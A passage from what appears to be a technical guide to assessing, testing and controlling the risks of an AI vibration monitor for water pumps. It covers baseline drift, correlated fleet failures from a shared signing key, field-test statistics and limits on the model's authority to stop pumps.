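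new b = b + 0.05 × (x − b)

Suppose a healthy pump vibrates at 2 mm/s until its bearing begins to wear, which adds 0.01 mm/s a day. The vibration initially rises faster than the baseline, but the baseline closes 5% of the gap each day, so it rises faster as the gap widens. The gap stops growing when the daily correction equals the daily increase in vibration, at 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2 mm/s. That is a fifth of the gap at which the monitor reports a fault.

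After 300 days, the pump vibrates at 5 mm/s, the baseline has risen to about 4.8 mm/s, and the monitor still reports that the pump is healthy. A monitor with a baseline fixed at 2 mm/s would have reported the fault after about 100 days.

By the same calculation, the monitor will immediately report a fault that adds 1.5 mm/s overnight. But it will never report steady wear that adds less than 0.05 mm/s a day, however bad the bearing gets, because the gap will never reach 1 mm/s.

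Slower learning helps the monitor detect wear but makes drift worse. If the baseline moved by only 1% a day, the monitor could catch wear that develops five times more slowly. But after a harmless change in the pump's speed, the baseline would take about 69 days to make half the adjustment, instead of 14. No percentage eliminates both risks, so the manufacturer has to decide how much of each to accept, or add a control that does not depend on the moving baseline.

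This failure is easy to overlook because the sensor is accurate, the firmware works as designed and nobody has attacked anything. To find it, the team can list everything the device learns in service and ask what would happen if each item slowly changed for the worse. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by changing the signal a little each day, which would count as poisoning.

### From an event to its likelihood

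"Model failure" is too vague to be a useful event in a risk record. If the team instead writes "the monitor learns bearing wear as normal and the bearing seizes," they can work out what happens next, both with and without a working standby pump.

Steimers and Schneider's risk process, which draws on safety standards for machinery and medical devices, divides likelihood into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance to avoid or limit the harm. Suppose repair records show that 2% of the 10,000 pumps, or 200, develop slow bearing wear each year. The monitors learn to treat the wear as normal on 30% of those, or 60 pumps. Technicians hear the problem in time on half of the 60, and the other 30 are wrecked.

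The breakdown shows the team where its estimate is fragile. If technicians stop listening to the pumps, the number of wrecked pumps doubles to 60, even though the bearings and the model are no worse than before.

Consequences can be harder to combine because they come in different kinds. Nassi and colleagues rate financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately, then use the worst rating as the overall impact. Opening an apartment window scored "severe" for safety because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy because someone could photograph the resident. The overall rating was therefore "critical", whereas an average would have been lower because the financial loss was negligible. A device team could use the same rule, with financial thresholds suited to a utility instead of a household.

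### The same expected loss in two different fleets

Suppose each of the 10,000 monitors has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. For example, one utility might have a weak password, while another leaves a cabinet unlocked. With N monitors and probability p, the expected number compromised is Np = 100. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from year to year, is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 10. In most years, between 80 and 120 monitors will be compromised.

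Now suppose the individual monitors are perfectly secure, but all of them trust the same signing key, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals it and uses it to take over the fleet. The expected number of compromised monitors is again 100 a year, but the actual number in any year will be either zero, with a 99% chance, or all 10,000, with a 1% chance.

| | Independent compromises | One shared key |
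|---|---|---|
| Expected number a year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | About 10 | About 995 |
| Chance of no compromises in a year | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that all 10,000 are compromised | Practically zero | 1% |

Most fleets lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two monitors, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. Small dependencies, such as a common installer or a shared password policy, can therefore greatly increase the variance in a large fleet.

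A ranking by expected loss ranks the two fleets equally because it uses only the product of probability and damage. But 10,000 failures at once are usually much more than 100 times as bad as 100 failures. If the manufacturer can replace 20 monitors a week, it can easily handle 100 scattered cases in a year. Replacing all 10,000 would take nearly ten years, and the manufacturer could not safely rely on over-the-air updates because the thief could sign them too.

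The shared key also removes the protection that standby pumps provide. Suppose the monitors are installed in 5,000 pairs, one on each main pump and one on its standby. If compromises are independent, the chance that an attacker compromises both monitors at a site in the same year is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, which averages half a site a year across the fleet. With the shared key, both monitors are compromised together, so the average is 50 sites a year, a hundred times as many.

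Expected loss can therefore capture part of the difference if the team counts districts without water instead of compromised monitors. But the average of 50 sites still does not show that the outcome is either none or 5,000. For every shared part, the team should also record the largest number of units that could fail together and compare it with its limit on how many pumps may stop on the same day.

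A 1% yearly chance that somebody steals the key adds up to almost 10% over a ten-year service life, so the yearly figure can make the risk seem smaller than it is.

### Can anyone estimate the likelihood of an attack?

A serious objection to the 1% figure is that attackers choose their targets, so past records predict attacks less well than they predict bearing wear. Attackers may ignore a product for five years, then attack every unit in a week because somebody has published a method. They also respond to defences, so protecting one part can make an attack on another more likely. On this view, any probability assigned to a deliberate attack is a guess, and putting it in a table makes it look like measured data.

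The evidence supports the objection. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemological Equation for Analysing Uncontrollable States in Complex Systems*, note that many cyber attacks go unreported and that attacks on connected devices may go undetected. Some totals are more predictable, and Radanliev and colleagues (2024) cite studies that found the overall frequency of data breaches was stable over time. However, this stability is more useful to an insurer with thousands of clients than to the maker of one pump monitor.

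A team can use a range of estimates. Suppose its security staff agree only that the yearly chance of key theft is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected number of compromised monitors then runs from 10 to 500, which is too wide to rank the risk by expected loss. But the worst case is 10,000 monitors at any probability in that range, so the team can decide to protect the key without agreeing on a more precise figure. If another decision depends on where in its range the true value falls, the team knows which estimate needs more work.

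Exploitability scores rate how easily attackers could succeed, without predicting what they want. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard for rating software flaws. The version that Radanliev and colleagues examined in 2021 gave a weight of 0.85 to flaws an attacker can reach through a wider network, and 0.62 to those reachable only from an adjacent one. They object that the weights came from expert opinion rather than data on probabilities. The order is sensible, since more people can reach the first kind of flaw, but the ratio between the weights doesn't mean that an attack on it is 37% more likely.

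Nassi and colleagues score an attack's likelihood by rating six factors from 0 to 3 and taking the average. An attack scores 2.5, or "very likely", if it needs a laptop (3), a competent hacker (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and an everyday action by the user (2). With the defences they propose, the average falls to about 1.17 (7 ÷ 6), which counts as "unlikely" because it is just below the cut-off of 1.2. One extra point on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely". Such scores help a team compare attacks and explain its reasoning, but the team should recheck a result this close to a cut-off.

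Exploit-prediction scores come closer to real probabilities. They use observed attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within a set period. However, they cover only flaws in public catalogues, so they would not help with a stolen signing key or a pattern on an umbrella.

The most radical reply is to ignore likelihood, assume that the attacker succeeds, and treat every risk whose consequences would be intolerable. This works well for the signing key, but applying it to everything would soon exhaust the budget, because almost any networked device could conceivably lead to disaster. A team choosing which of two disasters to prevent would also have to ask which is easier to cause, which is a judgment about likelihood.

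The objection rules out precise probabilities for attacks, but a team can still rank them. It can judge shared failures by their worst case, order other attacks by the effort they require, and use measured rates for wear and drift. The team should also label each likelihood as a measurement, a range or a judgement, so that an executive does not add up numbers of different quality.

### What research on cyber-risk estimation has achieved

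Researchers have described the cyber risks of connected devices more than they have measured them. In 2024, Radanliev and colleagues turned their advice on tracing dependencies into a risk model that addresses the problem illustrated by the shared key.

The model was tested on BoT-IoT, a dataset of device traffic that contains simulated attacks such as data theft and floods of unwanted traffic. Such a dataset can be used to check whether a method recognises attacks, but not to estimate how often they happen in service, because the people who built it decided how many to include.

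Medical devices have a longer tradition of formal risk management, but the same difficulty remains. *An Internet of Medical Things Cyber Security Assessment Model (IoMT-CySAM)* (Jaidi, Ksibi and Bouhoula, 2025) reviews guidance and methods from six sources and concludes that descriptive methods depend on subjective reasoning, numerical ones are highly complex, and automated tools do not cover the whole process. It classifies only two of the six, the ISO standards for medical devices and FAIR, as even partly quantitative. FAIR expresses risk in money, but it needs an estimate of how often losses occur, so it cannot supply the missing frequencies.

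A manufacturer can collect some of this evidence itself. Rejected updates, failed logins and returned sensors are better evidence about its own devices than a global estimate of cybercrime, although they will not identify next year's attackers.

### Ranking the pump monitor's risks

The pump monitor's team might arrive at the ranking below. As before, the figures are illustrative.

| Rank | Risk | Most units affected together | Basis for the likelihood |
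|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody steals the signing key | 10,000 | Range of 0.1% to 5% a year |
| 2 | The supplier delivers a poisoned model | 10,000 | Judgement |
| 3 | Monitors learn bearing wear as normal | Usually one, with about 30 wrecked pumps a year | Repair records |
| 4 | A batch of sensors contains a hidden circuit | All in the batch, but an attacker must trigger each one nearby | Judgement |
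| 5 | An attacker shakes the pipework to imitate a fault | One site | Effort and access required |

Learned-in wear is by far the most likely of the five risks to cause damage next year and would rank first on frequency alone. The signing key and the poisoned model rank higher because either could stop main and standby pumps across many districts on the same day. A utility with no standby pumps might reasonably rank learned-in wear first, since each missed fault could cut off its customers' water.

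## Testing the device under the conditions it will meet

The pump monitor's team works through its risks in ranked order, because under Measure 1.1 an organisation chooses metrics for its most significant risks first. Under Measure 2.3, the team demonstrates the device's performance in conditions similar to deployment, which here means a damp pump room with other machines running. The team then uses the results in risk analysis (clause 6.4.3) and risk evaluation (clause 6.4.4) under ISO/IEC 23894.

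An illustrative test plan could look like this:

| Risk | AI RMF entry | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops a healthy pump | Measure 2.3, 2.5 | Run monitors at several utilities for a year | False stops per pump per year |
| The monitor misses a fault | Measure 2.5 | Use recordings of bearings that are new to the model | Share of faulty bearings caught in time |
| The monitor learns wear as normal | Measure 2.6 | Replay vibration that rises by 0.01 mm/s a day | Vibration level at the first alert |
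| The sensor fails | Measure 2.6 | Loosen, disconnect or freeze it | Minutes until the alert |
| The supplier delivers a poisoned model | Measure 2.7 | Run the model on the manufacturer's own recordings | Misses for each type of fault |
| Somebody steals the signing key | Measure 2.7 | Rehearse replacing the key on test units | Hours until they reject the old key |

The team can already predict that the monitor will fail the wear test with the moving baseline from the previous section. That failure and the resulting design change belong in the record.

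The metrics exclude accuracy because, when faults are rare, a monitor can be highly accurate without detecting any. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, write accuracy as 1 − (1 − p) × (false alarm rate) − p × (miss rate), where p is the share of cases with a fault. If 2% of pumps develop a fault in a year, a monitor that never reports a fault has no false alarms and misses every fault, but is still 98% accurate.

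### Bearings that are new to the model

Laboratory tests of bearing-fault models often overstate their accuracy, usually because of how researchers divide the data. They record a few bearings on a test rig, cut the recordings into short segments, and use some for training and the rest for testing, so segments from the same bearing appear in both sets. The model can then learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault, which does not help it detect faults in a pump it wasn't trained on.

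Vieira and colleagues showed that testing a model on data from the bearings it was trained on can inflate its accuracy. They simulated 48 bearings whose faults nobody could detect with more than 90.3% accuracy, even in theory, and models tested this way scored above that limit. The practice is common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that they examined, eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by operating condition (such as load), and one did not explain its method. All but one reported results above 97%. In earlier studies that kept test bearings out of training, accuracy fell from near 100% to between 40% and 60%, although some of that fall may have come from having fewer bearings to train on.

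With the bearings properly separated, Vieira and colleagues set their models to catch 90% of the cases of each fault and measured how often each detector responded when its fault was absent.

| Dataset | Inner ring | Outer ring | Ball | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 6.5% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 46.3% |
| Paderborn University | 24.0% | 60.2% | – | – |
| Case Western Reserve University | 27.0% | 41.7% | 34.8% | – |

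Some of these errors are real faults labeled as the wrong type, so the rate of false alarms on healthy machines could be lower. The pump monitor also has two advantages over these models. It learns what is normal for its own pump, and it has thousands of chances to detect a fault that lasts for weeks. Even so, errors in 6.5% of windows would mean 94 errors per pump per day. A supplier who quotes 99% accuracy should have to disclose whether any bearing in the test data was also in the training data.

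The manufacturer should therefore keep whole pumps, and preferably whole utilities, out of the training data for testing. It should also test on bearings that wore out naturally, because Paderborn's own researchers found that models trained on deliberately damaged bearings did poorly on naturally worn ones. Variety of bearings matters more than hours of recording. On the Ottawa data, models trained on more bearings scored higher even though the total amount of training was about the same.

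### The model on the chip

A supplier usually trains a model on a large computer using 32-bit numbers. To fit the model on a small processor, engineers often convert these numbers to 8-bit integers, a kind of compression called quantisation. This rounds every value slightly, so the model on the device differs slightly from the one the supplier tested.

The accuracy a model loses in conversion is hard to predict. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, converted image classifiers of several sizes. The smallest, with 61,000 parameters, lost 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, one with about 420,000 lost a little over two points, and a much larger one lost 0.4 points or less, so size alone does not explain the difference. If a pump model lost two points of accuracy on healthy windows, it would misjudge 20,000 more of them in every million.

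Yadav also checked whether two common microcontrollers did the arithmetic correctly. The ESP32-S3 matched the reference calculation exactly, but only after Yadav patched vendor code that was writing outside its allotted memory. Further checks found three more defects in the same library. The RP2040 did not match the reference and took about twelve times as long per image (1.8 seconds against 0.15). The desktop program used to score every model's accuracy also did not match the reference. Mismatched arithmetic doesn't always change a classification, but a team that tests only on a desktop cannot know whether it does.

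Careless conversion can ruin a model. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) simulated converting a model's internal signals to 16 bits without first calibrating the numerical range. The model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.918 to 0.16, and the model stopped recognising one of its categories. Calibrating on five small batches of training data restored the original performance.

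*Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026), a review, warns that calibration on narrow data may preserve a benchmark score while worsening performance in the field. For instance, if engineers calibrate the pump model only on healthy pumps, the chip may clip the strong vibration of a failing bearing, which is the most important signal to capture.

A model can also match its server performance on one metric and do worse on another. In *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025), the model ranked the right animal first in 61.1% of cases on both a server and a small Arduino board. But mean average precision, which reflects how well the model ranks all the correct matches, was 50.1 on the server and 45.6 on the board. Outputs can differ even without compression. In *MicroBi-ConvLSTM* (2026), one model at full precision ran on only five of eight datasets, and on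 those its outputs agreed with the desktop version 89.6% of the time on average. The worst disagreement may have come from a problem in training.

For the pump monitor, the remedy takes little work. The team keeps a fixed set of recorded windows, including real faults, and runs it on the desktop and on every hardware version the manufacturer ships. It then compares the outputs value by value, as Yadav did, and investigates any difference before starting the field trial.

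### Sensors and surroundings

Recorded windows bypass the sensor, so the team also has to test complete monitors on running pumps. The team will find less published help with these tests. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) notes that researchers have studied how to detect erroneous vibration signals much less systematically than how to diagnose faults.

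Suppose the team wants to vary four things: the pump's speed (four settings), the sensor's production batch (three), the mounting (tight, slightly loose, or on aged adhesive) and the temperature (0°C, 20°C and 40°C). Testing every combination would take 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 trials. A well-chosen set of 12 can include every pair of settings at least once, such as a loose mounting at 0°C. This smaller set can miss a problem that occurs only when three settings are combined, so the team should add any three-way combination that its engineers have reason to suspect, which might include aged adhesive on a slow pump at 0°C.

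Under Measure 2.5, the team documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it developed the monitor. If all three sensor batches came from one factory, sensors from a second factory are outside the tested conditions, even if they have the same part number.

### Attacks and unfamiliar inputs

Security tests under Measure 2.7 should cover the attacks the team has ranked, using complete units with the production firmware. One group of testers can start with only a monitor bought through a dealer, and another with the source code and the model. For each attack, the team records the hours and equipment it took, how many units it could reach and how long a monitor took to recover. Under Measure 1.3, people who did not build the product should take part in the assessment, and they probably help most with security.

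An attack test with no successful attacks supports a narrower conclusion than a reliability test with no failures. A hundred failed attacks are not a random sample of future attacks, because the next attacker will look for a method the testers did not try. The team can report that two skilled people failed in three weeks, but it cannot use the hundred failed attacks to claim that the chance of success is below 3%.

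For Measure 2.6, the team should also test the monitor on inputs it was not designed to assess, such as a pump running at an untested speed, a signal frozen at one value, and a type of fault deliberately left out of training. The omitted fault is important because, as Vieira and colleagues point out, a pump may still be faulty when the model finds none of the faults it was trained to detect. The monitor passes if it detects that the input is unfamiliar, disables its own ability to stop the pump and alerts the control room.

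The team also needs to measure the share of ordinary windows that the monitor wrongly treats as unfamiliar. Otherwise, a monitor could pass even if it hands control back most of the time and protects very little.

### 5,256 false stops

The 10,000 monitors check a total of about 5.26 billion windows a year. If they make only one false stop per million windows after applying the rule of three bad windows in a row, there will still be 5,256 false stops a year.

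Suppose also that 200 pumps develop real faults in the year and the monitors catch 95% of them. (This assumes that the manufacturer has fixed the learning problem, which would otherwise hide 60 of the 200.) Then only 190 of the fleet's 5,446 stops, about 3.5%, are correct. This can happen even when the model works as intended, because healthy windows so outnumber faults that a tiny error rate produces far more false stops than correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

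A utility with 20 monitors would see ten or eleven false stops a year and one correct stop about every two and a half years. A high detection rate would then be of little use, because technicians would soon learn to restart the pump without inspecting it, and they would be right more than 96% of the time. If they inspected only one stopped pump in ten, about 19 of the 190 correct stops would lead to an inspection. Some technicians might also wire around the relay.

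The manufacturer can reduce false stops by raising the model's cut-off, the score above which a window counts as faulty, but it will then miss more faults. The team should measure both at several cut-offs. Illustrative results might be:

| Cut-off | False stops a year | Faults caught | Faults missed | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,256 | 190 | 10 | 3.5% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 15% |
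| High | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50% |

The agreed risk criteria allow one false stop per pump every ten years, or 1,000 a year across the fleet, which rules out the low cut-off in the table. The medium cut-off only just meets the limit, and five in six of its stops would still be false.

Compared with the medium cut-off, the high one avoids 850 false stops but misses 30 more faults, so it is the better choice if a missed fault does less harm than about 28 false stops. Where a reliable standby pump takes over within a minute, a false stop is only a nuisance and the medium setting is probably right. A utility without standby pumps has a harder decision, because either error can cut off the water. It may need a second check before any stop, which requires changing the design rather than the cut-off.

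The team should choose the cut-off before the field trial begins. If it tries several during the trial and reports the best, it has fitted the monitor to those pumps, and the reported result will look better than the monitor's performance on the rest of the fleet.

### How many trouble-free hours are enough?

Suppose false stops occur at random at a constant rate of r per pump per year. The chance of seeing none in T pump-years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. If the team sees no false stops in T pump-years, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T, a result known as the rule of three.

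| Claim: no more than one failure per device in | Trouble-free device-years needed | Device-hours | Time with 30 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 262,800 | 1 year |
| 100 years | 300 | 2.6 million | 10 years |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 | 26.3 million | 100 years |

The 30-pump trial in the mapping comes from the first row. The last row shows why testing before sale cannot establish a very low failure rate. A manufacturer that claims such a rate also needs other evidence, such as the use of a relay whose failure modes engineers already understand.

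A trial that allows no false stops is also hard to pass. A monitor with a true rate of one false stop every 20 years is twice as good as the criterion, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 pump-years without one. A trial of 48 pump-years that allows one false stop gives the same confidence and raises the chance of passing to 31%. The team has to choose the length and the number of false stops allowed in advance, because repeating the trial until the monitor passes would make the 95% confidence meaningless.

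The rule applies to detection too. To claim that the monitor catches at least 95% of faults, the team needs to test it on 59 different faulty bearings without a miss. Public datasets have far fewer. The Ottawa set has 20 bearings, so a model that caught the fault in every one would support a claim of only 86%.

All of this assumes that each unit tested provides independent evidence. Thirty relays more or less do, because they wear out separately, but 30 copies of a model have the same flaws. If the model misclassifies the hum of a certain motor as a fault, and none of the 30 pumps in the test has that motor, every copy will pass. Vieira and colleagues had a similar problem in their own tests, where up to 240 test segments came from only 24 recordings and many were nearly identical.

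A rough correction divides the number of units, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 monitors provide as much evidence as about eight independent ones, and a trouble-free year supports a claim of one false stop every 2.6 years instead of every ten. Adding monitors hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. The team has to reduce the correlation by choosing pumps with different motors, sizes, water conditions and installers, and 30 such pumps provide much better evidence than 300 in one city.

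The count also applies to only one version of the model. It restarts at zero for each new version, except for failures unrelated to the model, such as a sticking relay.

### NIST's draft evaluation framework

NIST is developing a more organised approach to such tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the first public draft of AI 200-2 on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft covers statistical machine learning models as well as language models and agents, so a pump monitor falls within its scope.

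The draft describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the pump monitor's plan, the year-long trial would probably be an Event, the vibration replay equipment a Tool, and the false-stop data a Block.

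A team with a plan like the one above could keep most of its tests, but it would have to write down its objectives before choosing metrics and then examine what the combined results support. Marks, a risk consultant, thinks the last stage may matter most to compliance staff, who tend to ask only whether a system passed. The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, so a buyer could not compare two monitors by asking whether each had been through a TEVV-Athlon.

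Marks also highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the manufacturer paid its engineers a bonus for reducing false stops, they could earn it by raising the cut-off until the monitor hardly ever stopped a pump. Reporting missed faults alongside false stops would reveal this. According to Marks, the draft recommends using several complementary methods and testing in real conditions rather than relying on benchmarks alone.

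NIST has a second, similarly named TEVV project. It is a "zero draft", a text that standards bodies can turn into a formal standard. NIST lists it at the outline stage and expects such drafts to change if a standards body adopts them. Reviewers of NIST's *Outline* could comment on how the proposal would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance on AI testing. A supplier that claims to follow "NIST's TEVV standard" should therefore say which document it means.

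### What the team could not measure

One of the questions Marks would put to any evaluation is what it did not test. Under Measure 1.1, the answer belongs in the record. For the pump monitor, the entries might be:

| Risk | Why the team cannot measure it | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger in the supplier's model | Nobody can try every possible input | Limits what the model can do on its own |
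| Theft of the signing key | Past records do not predict attackers | Plans for the worst case |
| A fault type missing from all recordings | The team has no examples | Keeps the twice-yearly inspections |
| Ageing over ten years | The oldest test unit is two years old | Recalls and examines a few old units each year |

Each entry also needs the name of the person who accepted the gap and a date for reviewing it. Ageing is the easiest of the four to forget because it will cause no trouble during the trial. Heating a monitor in an oven can speed up some of the changes in the adhesive, but the team will not know whether this matches eight years of ageing in a pump room until the first monitors have been in use that long.

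## Choosing controls for the device, the model and the network

Once a team has ranked and tested its risks, it has to treat them, under Manage 1.3 in the AI RMF and clause 6.5 in ISO/IEC 23894. Neither document has a catalogue of device controls that explains, for example, how to protect a signing key or wire a stop relay, so practitioners borrow from other sources. NIST expects them to do this for security. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) note in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that the AI RMF refers its users to two of NIST's general security frameworks.

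### Catalogues for the device and the network

NIST's reports on the Internet of Things are a good place for a device maker to start. IR 8259A lists six technical capabilities: a unique identity, configurable settings, data protection, access control, software updates and awareness of the device's own security state. IR 8259B adds four kinds of support from the maker, such as documentation and a way to receive reports of flaws. IR 8425 (2022) adapts both lists to consumer products and covers the app and the cloud service as well as the device.

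In April 2026, NIST replaced the parent report of the series with *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026). The new report recommends nine activities, six mainly for before sale and three for after it. The activities are meant to make products "securable", meaning that customers can keep them secure. For example, a utility cannot enforce its password policy if the monitor's default password is fixed.

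Fagan and colleagues count a component as part of the product if the product wouldn't work without it, so they include cloud services and gateways. But they leave out parts inside the device, such as the processor and presumably the vibration sensor. They cover only cybersecurity and give failing safely as an example of a concern outside that scope. A manufacturer could therefore complete all nine activities and still sell a monitor that stops pumps at the wrong moment.

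For consumer devices sold in Europe, the usual baseline is EN 303 645, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The 2024 edition groups its security provisions under 13 headings, beginning with a ban on universal default passwords. The provision that devices should keep working locally when they lose the network is also useful for safety, since a thermostat that follows it still heats the house during an internet outage. The standard does not cover whether a model's decisions are right.

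IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, suits the pump monitor better. It has two ideas that the consumer catalogues lack. The first is dividing a site into zones and controlling the connections between them. A utility could put its monitors in their own zone, with access to the update server and the control room but not the pump controllers. The second is a scale of security levels, from 1 (casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (skilled attackers with extensive resources), so a utility can state how strong an attacker the monitor should withstand. The IEC revises each part separately. Part 3-3, on whole systems, first appeared in 2013 and part 4-2, on components, in 2019, so a contract should give the part and the year.

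### Catalogues for the model

ETSI has also published a standard for the security of AI itself, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It followed a specification with the same title (ETSI, 2025), which set out 13 principles and broke them down into 72 trackable ones across five phases of the life cycle. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a British code of practice and to guidelines from the UK and US security agencies. The British code's principles include securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, and disposing of both properly, which are the controls to use against a poisoned model from a supplier.

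*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes systems with deep neural networks in its scope, according to the catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body. The entry links the standard to no EU directive or regulation, so a maker should not expect any legal presumption from following it.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first matters most to a device maker, but the third is also relevant because attackers could now find flaws in its devices faster. Megas and colleagues wrote the profile for organisations that already have a security programme, and it covers only cybersecurity. They warn that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and are difficult to fix. The maker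 has to limit what a model with such vulnerabilities can do.

The profile is still unfinished. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft.

NIST's planned control overlays would be more specific. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one use from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes overlays for five uses. The closest to the pump monitor is "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive AI", because the monitor's model predicts faults instead of generating text.

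In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of this overlay for discussion. NIST had hoped to issue a full public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but by 20 October 2026 the project page still listed only the outline and a concept paper. If a contract required "compliance with the NIST AI overlays" now, the supplier would have nothing to comply with.

Set against the pump monitor's five ranked risks, the catalogues leave clear gaps:

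| Risk | Possible control | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the signing key | Keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware and require two people to sign | IEC 62443-4-1, on secure development, covers private keys |
| The supplier delivers a poisoned model | Trace the training data and test each version on the manufacturer's own recordings | EN 304 223 |
| Monitors learn bearing wear as normal | Add a fixed vibration limit that learning cannot move | No security catalogue |
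| A batch of sensors contains a hidden circuit | Compare the sensor with a different kind of signal | Outside the scope of NIST's IoT report |
| An attacker shakes the pipework | Lock the pump room and add a second signal | IEC 62443 for tampering with the device, but not for the pipework |

None of the security catalogues covers learned-in wear, because it involves no attacker, yet it is the most likely of the five to cause damage. A second alarm with a fixed limit is a cheap control. In the earlier example, where wear adds 0.01 mm/s a day to a healthy pump's vibration of 2 mm/s, an alarm fixed at 4 mm/s would go off after 200 days, whatever the monitor had learned by then. A utility would need to set the limit for each type of pump, since a large old pump might vibrate at 4 mm/s when healthy.

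### How much authority to give the model

The most important control may be a decision about what a doubtful model output is allowed to do. The team has four main options.

The manufacturer can remove the model's authority to stop the pump, so that the monitor only raises an alert. The 5,256 false stops a year then become 5,256 false alerts, which waste technicians' time but leave the water on. A poisoned model also does much less damage. Bearing wear usually develops over weeks, so an alert gives somebody time to act, but it would be too slow for a fault that destroys a pump in minutes. If the manufacturer chooses this option, it should leave out the relay rather than just leave it unused by the firmware, because whoever steals the signing key could still use it.

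Requiring a second signal keeps the automatic stop but prevents the model's output from triggering it alone. For example, the monitor might also have to detect a rise in the bearing's temperature or a change in the motor's current. This option is attractive when false stops are the main problem and a different physical signal is available.

A simple hardware limit works regardless of the model's output. For example, a temperature switch on the bearing could stop the pump at 95°C even if the model classifies the pump as healthy. Engineers can test such a switch thoroughly, and nobody can reprogram it over the network. Because the manufacturer can't either, technicians have to visit every pump if 95°C turns out to be wrong. The switch may also act late, because a bearing often overheats only when it is close to failure.

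The last option is to have an operator approve each request to stop a pump. The operator may know that contractors are breaking concrete next door, which the pump's sensors can't detect. But people tend to dismiss advice that is often wrong, and at the low cut-off, an operator who refused every request would be right more than 96% of the time. The operator therefore needs evidence for judging each request, such as the vibration trace and last month's readings. The team also has to decide what the monitor does when nobody answers a request at night.

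The options can be mixed. The manufacturer might allow automatic stops at sites with a reliable standby pump and only alerts at the rest. 

A split of this kind puts the strictest limits where a wrong stop would do the most harm.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the manufacturer keeps the low cut-off and adds a check on the motor's current. The check lets through 10% of the false stops and 95% of the correct ones.

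| | Model alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| False stops a year | 5,256 | About 526 |
| Correct stops a year | 190 | About 180 |
| Faults missed a year | 10 | About 20 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 3.5% | About 26% |

The check removes about 4,730 false stops but misses about ten more faults, so it is worthwhile unless one missed fault does more harm than roughly 500 false stops. It also works better than raising the cut-off to medium, which caught the same 180 faults but with 1,000 false stops.

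Detecting fewer faults could even save more pumps if technicians then inspect more of the pumps that are stopped. If a 26% share of real faults among stopped pumps persuades technicians to inspect half of those pumps instead of one in ten, they will find about 90 real faults instead of 19.

These figures depend on the two signals failing for different reasons. Suppose half of the false stops come from disturbances that affect both the motor's current and the vibration, such as air in the pipe, and the check lets all of those through. About 2,891 false stops then remain, and only 6% of stops are correct. A second vibration sensor on the same pump would probably do even worse. The team should measure the 10% of false stops that pass the check using real false stops from the field trial, instead of multiplying two laboratory error rates.

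Requiring both of two signals to agree increases the number of missed faults. Safety engineers can avoid this by fitting three sensors and acting when any two agree. If each sensor gives a false signal 10% of the time and misses 5% of faults, and their errors are independent, the group gives a false signal 2.8% of the time and misses 0.7% of faults. This requires two more sensors on each pump, or 20,000 for 10,000 pumps.

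### A conventional controller around a learned one

Safety engineers generalize the hardware limit by having a conventional controller supervise the learned one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, describes this design but sets no requirements. The conventional controller compares the model's proposed action with fixed limits, preferably using its own sensor, and then either allows the action or substitutes a safe one.

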